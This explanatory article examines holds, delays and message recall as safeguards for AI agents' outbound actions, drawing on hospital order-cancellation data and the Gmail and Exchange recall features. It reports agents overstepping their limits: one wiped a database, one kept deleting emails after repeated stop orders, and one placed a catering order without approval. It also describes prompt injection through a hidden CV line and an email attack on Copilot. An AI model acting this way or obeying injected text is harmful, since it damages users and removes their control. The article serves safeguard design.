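# Delays, holds and recall for actions that AI agents send into the world

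## What a delay can and cannot do

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by operating other software as well as writing text. Agents send email, book travel, pay bills and change records. An outbound action is one that affects people or systems outside the user's control, and the user often cannot undo it. One of the older safeguards against mistaken actions is a delay between the order and its execution, which gives somebody time to stop it. Email services, banks, blockchains and stock exchanges had some form of delay, or some way to withdraw an act afterwards, before language models began sending messages on people's behalf.

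Suppose a furniture supplier tells its agent to email a quotation for 400 chairs to a client, and the agent picks the address of a different client with a similar name. The agent gives the order to send at 10:00:00, and the supplier's mail system holds the message in an outbox for thirty seconds. The message leaves at 10:00:30 and reaches the wrong client's mail server a second or two later. Someone there opens it at 10:20. The next morning that client, who now knows that another buyer pays less per chair, phones to ask for the same price.

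The supplier's options depend on the time. Until 10:00:30 it has a hold, which is a wait between the order and its execution during which someone can cancel the action. Cancelling at this stage leaves no trace outside the company. After 10:00:30 the supplier can only attempt a recall, which means trying to withdraw an action that has already left the sender. The recall works only if the client's mail system honours the request or a person there agrees to delete the message. By 10:20 the reader has seen the price, so even a successful recall removes only the email. The supplier can then turn to compensation, a further act that makes up for the first one without undoing it, such as a correction, a refund or (here, probably) a discount.

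Finality is the moment after which the sender can no longer undo an action without someone else's consent. In the example, it falls at 10:00:30, almost twenty minutes before anyone reads the message and a day before anyone relies on it. The sender therefore loses the power to prevent the harm without help well before the harm occurs.

Misdirected email was the most common data security incident that organisations reported to the UK's Information Commissioner between October and December 2024, at 21% of the total, according to Osterman Research's *Misdirected communications* (2025). It also led the list in Guernsey in the last quarter of 2025, when the island's data protection authority counted 61 reported breaches, according to ODPA's *Improved breach reporting by employees in final quarter of 2025*. These are counts of reports, so they don't give an error rate per message or any rate for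 agents.

### What changes when an agent presses Send

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges in an issue brief that "AI agent" has no settled definition. Its working description is a system that uses external tools to pursue goals. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) narrows the term to language-model systems that carry out multi-step plans with observable side effects, such as writing a file or sending a message. The narrower sense is the useful one here because a system without side effects takes no action that could be held.

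The language model inside an agent only produces text. To send an email, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool ("send email") and fills in fields such as recipient, subject and body. Ordinary software around the model reads the request and executes it. That software can hold the request, for example by accepting it at once and executing it thirty seconds later, and the model needs no new abilities.

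In *GoEX*, an early design for software that runs agents' actions, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use nearly the same example as the one above, in which a user asks an assistant to email the boss and it sends something sensitive to the wrong person. They point out that in an ordinary mail program, the user confirms the recipient and the body before clicking Send. With an agent, that check disappears unless someone puts it back. The user also can't see the steps that led up to the email, such as a database query or a web search, and often sees only the consequences.

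Speed makes this worse. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reported that the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds in April 2026. A person who briefly looked away would have missed the whole event. A thirty-second hold on the first deletion would have lasted more than three times as long, but it could have helped only if someone was watching.

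Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, was watching when an agent called OpenClaw began to trash and archive hundreds of her emails. She had asked it to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until she approved. She repeatedly told it to stop, but it carried on. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes her as saying that "I couldn't stop it from my phone." She had to run to her computer and kill the processes there. By her account, the inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its working memory, and her instruction to wait was lost in the compression. The deletions stayed inside her own account, so they were not outbound actions, but a hold on outbound actions could fail the same way if it were only an instruction to the model. The hold has to be built into the software that executes the tool calls, and the person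 who needs to cancel an action has to be able to reach the cancel button.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and agents and found that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, was working alone for longer. Only a tiny fraction of actions had irreversible consequences. Digital Watch's account of the study, *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, gives messages to external recipients as an example. A tiny fraction of a very large number of actions can still be a lot of emails, but the finding suggests that a hold on outbound actions alone would not slow most of an agent's work.

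In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue that when people stop supervising each step, the work of checking moves into the surrounding software, and that a checkpoint after a message is delivered comes too late to count as consent. They reviewed 63 public papers and documents about agent systems. The agents' access to tools was clearly visible in 40 of them, the placement of checkpoints in 6, and any means of recovery in 2. The count covers only what developers publish, and some may well have controls that they do not describe. Still, a user usually cannot learn from the documentation whether a given agent's email is held before it is sent.

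An agent can also act on a stranger's orders through prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material the agent reads and the agent follows it as if it came from the user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may do so. Language models have no built-in distinction between instructions and data; both are text from which they predict the next word. He therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the weakness. If the model can use tools, an attacker could at worst do anything that direct access to those tools would allow.

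His advice is to rely more on fixed safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. A hold in the mail system is one such safeguard. It lets the supplier cancel a wrong email without knowing whether the cause was a similar name in the address book or a hidden line in a PDF. But an email caused by an attack may be harder to catch than an accidental one, because the attacker can choose the wording, and perhaps the hour, to avoid suspicion.

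### Which actions can be undone at all

Database designers met this problem decades ago. Gray (1981) sorted the actions in a transaction into "unprotected" actions, which need no undoing, "protected" actions, which the system must be able to undo, and "real" actions, which nobody can undo. The standard way to handle a real action is to delay it. The rule in *The Transaction Concept*, Virginia Tech's lecture slides on Gray's paper, is to defer the action until the transaction commits. Course notes from Temple University give the example of a cash machine, which pays out only after the system has decided that the withdrawal will stand.

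Zhai and colleagues apply the same idea to agents, sorting their actions into four classes. Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, change nothing in the world. Reversible actions have an exact inverse, so an agent that creates a file can delete it. Compensable actions have no inverse but can be acceptably repaired, for example by sending a correction after a mistaken email or cancelling a ticket for a fee. Irreversible actions, such as settling a payment or deleting data without a backup, have no acceptable repair.

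They also argue that a better model doesn't help once an action is taken. After an agent has sent an email, for example, repairing the damage takes as much work with a better model as with a worse one. Different tools or a different order of work do help, and one of their suggestions is to defer the irreversible steps.

Some researchers would not call a sent email repairable. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions into five classes and puts the deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in the worst one, even where the sender can delete the stored message. Under its criteria, exact restoration is possible only if there is a full record of the earlier state, the authority to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider who has seen, received or acted on the change. An email fails the last condition when it arrives. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026)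 is as strict and gives any action with an external side effect a reversibility score of zero.

Both views seem right about different emails. A correction five minutes later repairs nearly everything if the supplier sent the right client a wrong price, but almost nothing if it sent the right price to the wrong client. Both emails use the same tool call and differ only in the content of the fields, so it is hard to assign the tool a fixed class. Waghmare and Sufi ran into a similar problem. Their draft register of 536 agent tools puts 115 in the irreversible class, but when one of them reviewed a sample with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were higher.

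One option is to forbid any action that can't be undone. Kang and colleagues tested a gate that refuses a tool call when it finds no good enough way to restore the earlier state. On simulated airline tasks, four of six models scored better with the gate. On retail tasks, one of the stronger models, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on a scale where 1 is full success. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so some of that drop may come from harmful actions the gate was right to block. But a supplier has little use for an agent that is never allowed to send a quotation. A hold is milder because the action still happens after a delay.

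*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), in a survey of such controls, describes *Cordon*, a newer system that collects an agent's outward effects in an outbox and checks them together before releasing any. After release, whether an action can be undone depends on what the mail provider or the bank will allow. Devvret Rishi of the security company Rubrik, which sells a "rewind" function for files and databases that an agent has changed, says in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* that bank transfers and actions outside an organisation are harder to reverse.

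### When a hold is worth its cost

A hold of length w pays for itself when

p × L × s × F(w) > C(w)

The left side is the average loss that the hold prevents per action. p is the chance that the action is wrong, and L is the loss if a wrong action goes through. F(w) is the detection curve, the share of mistakes that someone notices within time w, and s is the chance that an attempt to cancel works. C(w), on the right, is the loss caused by making the action wait.

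Suppose one in a hundred of the supplier's quotations is wrong (p = 1%), a wrong one costs $200 on average, someone notices 30% of the mistakes within thirty seconds, and cancelling always works. A thirty-second hold then saves, on average, 0.01 × $200 × 1 × 0.3 = $0.60 per message. The supplier should use the hold if the wait costs less than that, which it almost certainly does when the client expects the quotation some time today.

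The formula is simple but can mislead, starting with L, which should be the loss that remains after whatever repair is possible later. If a correction would recover half of the $200 anyway, the hold saves $0.30, not $0.60. The dispute over classes therefore matters in practice, because an early hold is worth more when a later correction can repair less of the damage.

Besides the cost of waiting, C(w) includes the cost of having someone check the outbox. If a check takes ten seconds and the person earns $36 an hour, it adds ten cents per message. Skipping the check avoids that cost, but F(w) then drops to zero and the hold saves nothing.

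F(w) may never reach 100%, however long the wait. Some mistakes become visible only when the recipient reacts, for example when the wrong client writes back to ask why it has received a quotation for chairs, and no hold can catch those. Patil and colleagues argue that people find it much easier to judge the result of an action than a proposal for one, so it is better to let the agent act and to offer an undo. For an email the advantage seems small, because the draft in the outbox shows the same address and text that the recipient would see. They also grant that an email can't be undone after a short while, so for such actions they propose limiting the possible damage instead, for instance by letting the agent read mail but not send it.

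The 30% is the weakest number in the example. Researchers have measured how long it takes to notice mistakes in hospital orders and deleted posts, but there the person who noticed the mistake had usually made it, and so knew what they had meant to do. The owner of an agent may not know that an email exists. So the first question about any delay is who is watching, and whether that person (or a checking program) can see the action while it waits.

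Whether they can still stop it, the s in the formula, matters just as much. Yue saw the mistake as it happened but had no working way to cancel from where she was. In another case, which Semafor's *How I jailbroke an OpenClaw PR agent* reported in March 2026, an agent on a student's events project placed a £1,426 catering order without approval. The agent then lost its email access, which may have prevented another order but had no effect on the first.

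Under a default-proceed rule, a held action goes ahead unless someone objects before the hold ends; under a default-cancel rule, it lapses unless someone approves it. The formula above describes default-proceed. Default-cancel stops more mistakes, but it also stops good work. If one quotation in a hundred is wrong and nobody checks the outbox, default-cancel blocks that one along with 99 that clients were waiting for. *Right to History* (2026), a proposal for software that controls and records what agents do, nevertheless uses default-cancel, treating an expired hold as a refusal.

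Finally, the formula adds up costs as if one person bore them all, but a delay can protect one person while making another wait. In the example, the supplier avoids the loss and the client waits for the price, which hardly matters when the delay is thirty seconds. If a payment is held for four days and a house purchase depends on it, the person waiting may be a seller who never agreed to the safeguard and gains nothing from it.

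## How soon people notice their own mistakes: hospital orders and deleted posts

The supplier example used an invented figure of 30% for the share of mistakes that someone notices within thirty seconds. Measured figures are scarce because people who catch their own mistakes usually fix them and tell nobody. Researchers can find unreported mistakes in hospitals, because clinicians there order drugs, scans and blood tests through software that logs the time of every order and cancellation.

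### How a cancelled order reveals a mistake

Suppose a doctor opens one patient's record, stops to answer a nurse's question, and then orders a blood thinner, thinking a different patient's record is on the screen. She places the order at 9:00, sees the name at the top of the page and cancels at 9:04, and places the same order for the right patient at 9:05. The first patient never receives the drug and nobody files a report, but the log contains the order, the cancellation and the new order.

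The retract-and-reorder measure flags any order in the log that a clinician cancels within 10 minutes and then places for a different patient within the next 10 minutes. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) tested the measure by telephoning the clinicians soon afterwards. Of 223 flagged events, 170 (76.2%) were orders for the wrong patient. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023), a review of 15 papers, traces many false alarms to specialist rounds, such as those for intravenous feeding, where doctors cancel orders quickly for other reasons.

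Using this search, Adelman and his team estimated that clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. An earlier analysis of voluntary staff reports had found an average of only nine per hospital. One in six clinicians at the four hospitals placed such an order that year, according to *Measure Worksheet 2723*, a review by the National Quality Forum, a US body that endorses measures of healthcare quality.

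*A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes the interviews used to check whether the cases found by the search were really errors. A researcher phones the clinician within six hours and asks open questions about what happened, without asking them to admit an error. Two clinicians then judge each case separately and count it as a false alarm if they are unsure, so the share of confirmed errors is, if anything, too low.

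In the phone interviews, interruptions accounted for 80.6% of wrong-patient orders, and clicking on the neighbouring name in a list accounted for only 10.6%. Focus groups and surveys had suggested that most of these errors came from doctors clicking on the neighbouring name.

Deleted social media posts are much harder to interpret than hospital orders. In *Tweets are forever*, Almuhimedi, Wilson and colleagues (2013) studied 1.6 million tweets that 292,000 users deleted in one week, more than five per user. The deleted tweets differed from other tweets in the apps used to post them, their emotional vocabulary and the days of the week they appeared. These differences don't show whether someone deleted a tweet because it was a mistake, such as posting from the wrong account, or because they changed their mind, perhaps after a joke got no replies. When a hospital order reappears a minute later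 under another patient's name, the second order shows what the doctor meant to do. A deletion usually leaves no such clue, so a curve of deletion times would mix mistakes with regret and tidying up.

### How fast the cancellations come

Spector and colleagues studied a large hospital system where clinicians placed 21,401,986 orders in 2018. The clinicians cancelled 385,965 of these orders (1.8%) within 30 minutes, or more than a thousand a day. Of the cancelled orders, 11,537 (3.0%) fitted the wrong-patient pattern, or about one in every 1,900 orders placed. Clinicians reordered another 29% for the same patient with a detail changed, such as the dose. The other 68% are a mix of orders that the clinician replaced with something different, mistakes that needed no replacement, and cancellations unrelated to a mistake.

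Most quick cancellations seem to be corrections. *Develop and Validate Health IT Safety Measures to Capture Violations* (Adelman, 2022) reports interviews about 344 orders of all kinds that clinicians had cancelled within half an hour. The original order was an error in 260 cases (76%).

When Spector's team extended the window to 12 hours, more than half of all cancellations still fell in the first 30 minutes. Garrod and his co-authors review a study in which the median time from order to cancellation was 0.38 hours, or about 23 minutes, for orders that staff had explicitly marked as mistaken.

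Raw cancellation times probably overstate how long people take to notice their mistakes, because a smaller share of late cancellations correct mistakes. In one study in the same review, 66% of drug orders stopped within 45 minutes were inappropriate, compared with 55% of those stopped within two hours. The drop is much steeper for wrong-patient orders. Adelman's interviewers confirmed a wrong-patient error in 188 of 245 flagged events where the clinician cancelled within 10 minutes, but in only 24 of 84 where the clinician cancelled between 10 and 30 minutes.

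Spector and colleagues also give counts at five-minute intervals for one kind of mistake, a drug order with the wrong frequency (such as every four hours instead of every 24). The table shows how many such orders, out of about 6.2 million orders, the clinician had cancelled by each point. In each case, the same clinician placed the order again within 10 minutes and changed only the frequency. Interviews confirmed 86% of a sample of 151 as errors.

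| Time since the order | Cancelled so far | Share of the 30-minute total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 6,184 | 47% |
| 10 minutes | 8,560 | 65% |
| 15 minutes | 10,252 | 78% |
| 20 minutes | 11,568 | 88% |
| 25 minutes | 12,549 | 95% |
| 30 minutes | 13,186 | 100% |

People catch fewer mistakes in each successive five minutes. They made 6,184 cancellations in the first five minutes, 2,376 in the next five and 637 in the last five. If mistakes caught during a hold followed the same pattern, most would be caught early, and doubling the hold from 15 minutes to 30 would increase the number caught by less than a third.

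The table is much less informative about very short holds. Its first step is at five minutes, sixty times as long as the five-second window Gmail gives users to undo a sent message. The supplier's 30% would fit these figures only if nearly two thirds of the cancellations in the first five minutes came in the first thirty seconds, which is possible but looks optimistic. Other research doesn't fill the gap. The study that found 66% of stopped orders inappropriate included only orders that had stood for at least a minute, so it left out the mistakes that a thirty-second hold would catch.

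### Mistakes that nobody notices

All these figures share a flaw: they count only errors that somebody caught and corrected. When the NQF committee reviewed the wrong-patient measure, one member raised this problem and could not see how the measure related to the errors that reach a patient.

The problem is easy to state in terms of the detection curve. F(5), the share of *all* mistakes that someone notices within five minutes, is what a hold needs. The log gives only G(5), the share of the mistakes noticed within 30 minutes that someone had already noticed after five. The two are related by

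F(5) = G(5) × F(30)

and the log doesn't contain F(30). In the table, G(5) is 47%. If clinicians notice 90% of wrong frequencies within half an hour, then F(5) is 42%. If they notice only 40%, it is 19%. The table would look exactly the same in both cases. It shows the shape of the curve but not its height.

To find how high the ceiling is, researchers also need to count the mistakes that got through. *Retrospective cohort study of wrong-patient imaging order errors* attempts this for scans that involve radiation. Among 293,039 orders, it found 151 for the wrong patient. Clinicians cancelled 148 of them in time, and the other 3 reached the patient. On these numbers, clinicians catch 98% of such mistakes, which would be a very high ceiling.

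The 98% figure is probably too high. A scan of the wrong patient is counted only if someone later recognises it as a mistake, and hospital staff report few of the things that go wrong. The NQF worksheet cites one study in which voluntary reports picked up 4 of 393 cases of harm to patients, and another in which they picked up 8 of 120. If wrong-patient scans were reported at the rate in the second study, the three known scans would imply a true total of about 45, and clinicians would have caught 77% of the wrong-patient orders. Hospitals may track radiation better than most other things, so 77% could be too low, but three events are too few for any reliable estimate.

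The same flaw makes it hard to compare places. Garrod and his co-authors give wrong-patient rates of 142 to 202 per 100,000 orders in emergency departments and 27.8 in an intensive care setting. Emergency doctors see more patients and probably make more of these mistakes, but they might also notice them sooner, and either would raise the measure.

In the second part of their study, Adelman and colleagues randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to one of three groups. One group saw an alert asking them to verify the patient's identity, another had to re-enter the patient's identification, and the third ordered as usual. Over 901,776 ordering sessions, the alert reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16%, and re-entry reduced them by 40%. These events include only mistakes that clinicians noticed, so a change that made them worse at noticing would also have lowered the count. That seems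 unlikely here because both changes made clinicians look at the patient's identity before ordering. If the drop does reflect fewer mistakes, a check before ordering can prevent a good share of them, including some that nobody would have noticed during a hold.

### Slips and wrong judgements

How quickly people notice a mistake depends on what kind it is. Adelman's 2022 report uses a standard distinction from research on human error, between slips and wrong judgements. A slip happens when someone has a sound plan but carries it out wrongly, as when a doctor clicks on the wrong name. The report groups memory lapses with slips. A wrong judgement is a bad plan carried out as intended, such as ordering the usual dose for a patient whose kidneys are too weak for it.

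According to the interviews, 97% of wrong-patient orders were slips or lapses. Among orders with the wrong dose, frequency or route (for example, by mouth instead of into a vein), 62% to 69% were errors of judgement, mostly because the clinician had not adjusted for the patient's weight, age or test results.

Clinicians noticed 93% of their own wrong-patient errors without help, but pharmacists and other colleagues caught a substantial share of the wrong doses, frequencies and routes. The log doesn't show this difference, because the measure requires the same clinician to cancel the order but doesn't record whether someone else prompted them. So the wrong-frequency table above includes many mistakes that a colleague noticed.

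Slips also seem to come to light sooner. Among the errors that interviewers confirmed and clinicians cancelled within half an hour, 89% of wrong-patient orders were cancelled within 10 minutes, compared with 75% of wrong-frequency orders. Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers interviewed whichever clinicians they could reach on weekdays during office hours. In the wrong-frequency sample, clinicians had cancelled 77% of the flagged orders within 10 minutes, compared with 65% in the full log. But the same bias should affect both kinds of mistake, so the gap between them may well be real.

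A likely explanation is that a doctor who has slipped, for example by choosing the wrong patient, still knows what she meant to do. One look at the name on the screen is enough to show her the error. A doctor who wrongly believes that a dose is right will still think so when she rereads the order. More time helps her only if she gets a new fact, such as a test result, or hears from a colleague who knows better.

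There is little direct evidence on how clinicians notice their own mistakes. Garrod and colleagues reviewed the research and found only one study of clinicians' strategies for catching their own errors. In other work, physicians said they usually saw the mistake when they reviewed an order after signing it. Nurses often noticed because the order didn't fit the patient's condition, or because a task they expected was missing from their list.

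One clinician described placing orders in a hurry and relying on the pharmacist to catch the errors. This is a single remark, but it illustrates a risk of any such safeguard. If people take less care because they know someone can still stop the order, they make more mistakes, and the safeguard has to catch more of them just to keep patients as safe as before.

### When an agent made the mistake

Choosing the wrong client's address from a list is much like choosing the wrong patient's record. Judging by the hospital figures, an employee of the furniture supplier who did this would have had a good chance of noticing within minutes. When an agent does it, nobody at the company has the feeling of having just clicked the wrong name. The owner may know which client should get the quotation, but that only helps once they look at the address.

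The hospital logs offer little direct evidence on such cases, since the search that Spector and colleagues describe leaves out orders generated by computers. The closest case is an order that software has partly filled in. A doctor can prescribe a drug at fixed times or "as needed", and the ordering system may enter one schedule by default. In Adelman's interviews, 70% of the mistakes about this choice were slips or lapses, some of them failures to change the default. The clinicians caught only 58% of these mistakes themselves, compared with 93% for wrong-patient orders. This difference is consistent with people being worse at noticing something they didn't enter themselves, but it is weak evidence because the sample contained just 40 confirmed errors, and some were ordinary misclicks.

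The owner is more like the hospital pharmacist, who reads an order that somebody else has written. Pharmacists can be very good at catching mistakes. In one study in Garrod's review, they cancelled nearly half of the mistaken drug orders. But reading every order is part of their job. Someone may use an agent to deal with their email precisely to avoid reading it.

For an agent's actions, then, the detection curve is better written as a product:

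F(w) = r(w) × d

Here r(w) is the share of mistaken actions that the owner looks at within time w, and d is the chance that they recognise the mistake when they look. Suppose the supplier looks at one held email in five within thirty seconds, and spots a wrong address three times out of four. F(w) is then 0.2 × 0.75 = 15%, half the figure in the earlier example, and the hold saves $0.30 per message instead of $0.60. These figures depend mostly on the owner's habits. A longer hold raises r(w) only if the owner returns to the outbox before it ends, and a notification that they swipe away does not raise it.

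The other factor, d, depends on whether the agent departed from the owner's wishes or followed a mistaken instruction. If the agent picks the wrong address, a careful reader can see that the email in the outbox conflicts with what the owner wanted. But if the owner forgot that the cost of timber has gone up and told the agent to quote last year's price, the draft will look right to them however long it waits. A colleague who knows the current prices might catch the mistake.

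The nurses' other clue was an expected task that never appeared. Similarly, the right client may eventually phone to ask where its quotation is, but that call, like a reply from the wrong client, would almost certainly come after a short hold had ended.

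## Email: Gmail's Undo Send and Microsoft's message recall

Gmail's Undo Send holds a message for a few seconds before sending it, so the sender can cancel it without anyone else's cooperation. Microsoft's message recall tries to delete a message from the recipient's mailbox after delivery. It can begin hours later, but it works only if the recipient's mail system carries out the deletion.

### Five seconds in Gmail

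Michael Leggett, a designer at Google, announced an optional Gmail feature in *New in Labs* (Leggett, 2009) that held each message for five seconds after the user clicked Send. During that time, the user could click an Undo link to return to the draft. The last straw for Leggett had been an email to the wrong Larry. Without the feature, he wrote, he could only rush to close his browser or unplug the internet, and Gmail almost always sent the message first.

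He thought five seconds would be enough to catch most regrettable emails. He gave no measurements, but said the feature had saved him several times. Google's later announcements don't include figures either, so nobody outside the company can tell how often people press Undo or how many mistakes they miss.

The hospital figures make the theory look doubtful. Among the wrong drug frequencies that clinicians cancelled within half an hour, only 47% were cancelled in the first five minutes. If those early cancellations came at a steady rate, less than 1% of the half-hour total came in the first five seconds. The real share is probably higher, because people notice some slips the moment they click, but it would have to be over sixty times higher for a five-second delay to catch most of these mistakes.

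A short hold may work better for email than for drug orders. Leggett's examples were a forgotten attachment and a message telling the birthday girl that he couldn't come to her surprise party. These are slips, whereas many of the wrong frequencies in drug orders were errors of judgement. He also seems to have been thinking of mistakes he noticed immediately. A short hold can't help with the other kind of regret he mentioned, which comes the morning after.

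Undo Send follows a default-proceed rule. If the user closes Gmail or the browser crashes during the five seconds, Google still sends the message. This makes sense because most emails are fine, and someone who clicks Send and shuts their laptop expects the email to go. If Gmail cancelled it instead, they might not find out until the recipient complained. But a user who panics about a bad email has to click Undo, because closing the browser doesn't stop it.

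Google made Undo Send a regular Gmail setting in June 2015. According to Google's *Undo Send for Gmail on the web* (2015), it was off by default for anyone not already using the experimental version. By February 2023 the default had changed, and Levine's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds* (2023) described a five-second window that users could extend to 10, 20 or 30 seconds.

Which?'s *How to unsend an email* lists the same four choices and notes that phone users need a computer to change the setting. Outlook, Microsoft's mail program, has a similar delay on computers, but its phone app sends immediately. Apple Mail lets users set a delay on both computers and phones.

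A thirty-second wait would cause almost no trouble for most email, though it might annoy someone who has just told a client on the phone, "I'm sending it now". But users get the longer window only if they selected it before making the mistake.

Gmail can also hold a message for much longer. Google's *Write now send later with schedule send* (2019) introduced a command for choosing the date and time a message is sent. Until then, the message stays in a folder called "Scheduled". Google presented this as a convenience for people working across time zones, but it also works as a hold. The furniture supplier could schedule every quotation for an hour ahead and read through the folder before the messages go out. It would have to choose a time for each message, though, and the delay would help only if someone checked the folder.

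### Deleting a message after delivery

Outlook for Windows has had a recall command for almost as long as it has existed. In the classic version, the sender's Outlook sent each recipient a second message instructing the recipient's copy of Outlook to delete the first. This worked only if the recipient used Outlook for Windows and had it open, and only if the original was still in the inbox and had not been opened, even on a phone.

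Many recalls failed as a result. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Exchange Online Rolls Out Improved Message Recall* cites Microsoft figures from around 2019 for Exchange Online, the company's hosted mail service for organisations. Users tried to recall messages 800,000 times a day, and 40% of the attempts succeeded, which left about 480,000 failures a day. The number of attempts also shows that many people notice a mistake only after sending the message.

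Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023) describes a replacement that moves the deletion from the recipient's computer to the mail service. Suppose an employee at the furniture supplier emails a salary list to the wrong colleague at 10:00 and notices at 10:05. The recall then goes as follows:

1. She opens the message in her Sent folder and chooses to recall it. Outlook creates a recall message addressed to the colleague.
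2. A program inside Exchange Online intercepts the recall message before delivery.
3. The program finds the original in the colleague's mailbox by its identifier, even if he has moved it to another folder, and permanently deletes it. It then discards the recall message.
4. The next time the colleague's phone or laptop synchronises with the mailbox, the salary list disappears.
5. If the service can't reach the mailbox, it keeps trying for up to 24 hours before it marks the recall as failed.
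6. The employee receives an email, usually within 30 seconds, with a link to a report that shows the result for each recipient.

Microsoft's comparison table lists an average success rate of 40% for the classic version and over 90% for the new one. These are the company's own figures, and they don't quite match the text around the table, where Microsoft puts the old rate at about 50% and calls the new version more than twice as effective. That claim is possible with the table's 40% but not with 50%, which would put the new rate above 100%.

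The claim that recall became more than twice as effective is based on several months of use by Microsoft's own employees. Office 365 for IT Pros points out that an organisation sending most of its email to outsiders would do much worse.

A recall counts as a success when the service deletes the message, even if someone has already read it. The classic version could not delete a message that the recipient had opened, so those attempts failed. The new version can, and Microsoft names this as one reason for the higher success rate. If the colleague read the salary list at 10:03 and now knows what everybody earns, a recall at 10:05 still counts as a success.

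The 90% is therefore too high a value for s, the chance that an attempt to cancel works, when the aim is to keep something secret. It is more realistic for stopping people from relying on an old version. If the employee had sent a colleague last year's price list, deleting it would help even after the colleague had read it, especially as Outlook can send a corrected message in its place.

Some copies survive even a successful recall. The service removes copies that a recipient's mailbox forwarded automatically within the same organisation, but it can't remove copies the recipient forwarded by hand or through an inbox rule. If the mailbox is under a legal hold, investigators can still find the deleted message.

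At first, Exchange deleted recalled messages without telling recipients, which puzzled some who had already read them. Microsoft later added an optional notice, off by default (*Exchange Online Message Recall Updates*, 2024). Administrators can send it to all recipients or only to those who had read the message. Practical 365's *Follow Up Improvements for the “New” Message Recall* recommends the second setting for organisations that worry about vanishing messages. That seems sensible, since notifying the others would only make them curious about a message they might never have known existed.

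The same update introduced an age limit for recalls. The default is 365 days, and administrators can set anything from five minutes to ten years. Practical 365 calls recalling a year-old message an exercise in futility, which is fair if the goal is to keep people from reading it.

### Why recall usually stops at the organisation's edge

Email providers pass messages to each other using SMTP, the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol. Once the receiving server replies that it has accepted a message, that server is responsible for delivering it, and SMTP has no command for taking it back. The sender can send another message asking for the first to be deleted, but the protocol doesn't require the receiving provider to comply.

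This is why the supplier in the opening example loses control at 10:00:30, when its message leaves the outbox. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* (2026) says that a company that sends confidential text in an unprotected email to a Gmail or Proton address can do nothing about it. Encryption that restricts who can open the message would help only if the sender had applied it before sending.

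Messaging apps such as WhatsApp, iMessage and Slack can withdraw messages more easily than email services can, because one company controls the software at both ends. Slack can delete a message from its own servers, while WhatsApp has to have its app on the recipient's phone delete the copy there. Each company decides how long after sending a message can be withdrawn, and none of them can delete a screenshot the recipient has taken.

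But a company that controls both ends may still not allow recall. Microsoft runs mailboxes for many organisations, and Office 365 for IT Pros, writing about the 2023 version, reported that Microsoft already had the technical means to recall messages between them. Microsoft chose not to, citing privacy and legal reasons.

Tony Redmond, who wrote the Practical 365 analysis, couldn't see why privacy should prevent people from recalling their own messages. He thought other objections were stronger. One is that email is like a letter, which nobody would let the sender take back once it was in the addressee's mailbox. Another is that if a client recalls an email after an employee has acted on it, the employee's company has no record of why the employee acted.

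Redmond also worried about attackers. At the Black Hat security conference in 2024, researchers showed how prompt injection in an email could change the answers that Microsoft's Copilot assistant gave, so that it persuaded a user to transfer money to the wrong account. If outsiders could recall their messages, the attacker could delete the email afterwards and remove much of the evidence.

Microsoft announced message recall between organisations in May 2026. *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) explains that the receiving organisation controls the feature, which is off by default. Its administrator has to turn the feature on and list the outside organisations whose recalls it will accept. Recalls from any other outside organisation fail. Permission applies in only one direction. If a supplier lists a client, the client can recall what it sent to the supplier,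 but the supplier does not gain the ability to recall what it sent to the client.

A client that lists the supplier agrees in advance to let it undo some of its mistakes, so sending a message no longer makes it final. The list also partly addresses Microsoft's worry about attackers, since strangers can't recall anything, but an attacker who took over an account at a listed partner still could.

Cross-tenant recall appears to have reached at least some customers. Microsoft planned to roll it out between mid-August and early September 2026, and its roadmap entry, *Introducing Exchange Online Cross-tenant Message Recall* (2026), changed to "Rolling out" on 18 August. Topedia's *Cross-tenant Message Recall in Exchange Online*, written by a system engineer, shows the settings and a recall report with results for external recipients. Neither source confirms that the rollout is complete.

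The new feature would help with the misdirected quotation only if the wrong client also used Microsoft 365, had turned on outside recall and had put this supplier on its list. A client that buys chairs once every few years probably won't do this, though large partners that exchange confidential documents every week may well do it for each other.

### The race with the reader

A recall keeps a secret only if the sender notices the mistake before the recipient reads the message. Good data on tweets at least illustrates how quickly people can see a message. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, checked the view counts of 21,685 tweets 99 times each over about half an hour. On average, views came in fastest 72 seconds after posting.

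That is well after Gmail's longest undo window closes, but early compared with how long people take to notice mistakes. If people noticed bad tweets no faster than clinicians noticed wrong drug frequencies, most corrections would come after the busiest moment.

Deleting a tweet after its views peak can still help, because views keep arriving for hours. In a second sample of about 5,000 tweets, the median tweet took 79.5 minutes to collect half the views it would have after a day. Only a tenth of tweets reached that point within 7.2 minutes, so someone who deletes a tweet after seven minutes will usually avoid more than half of that day's views.

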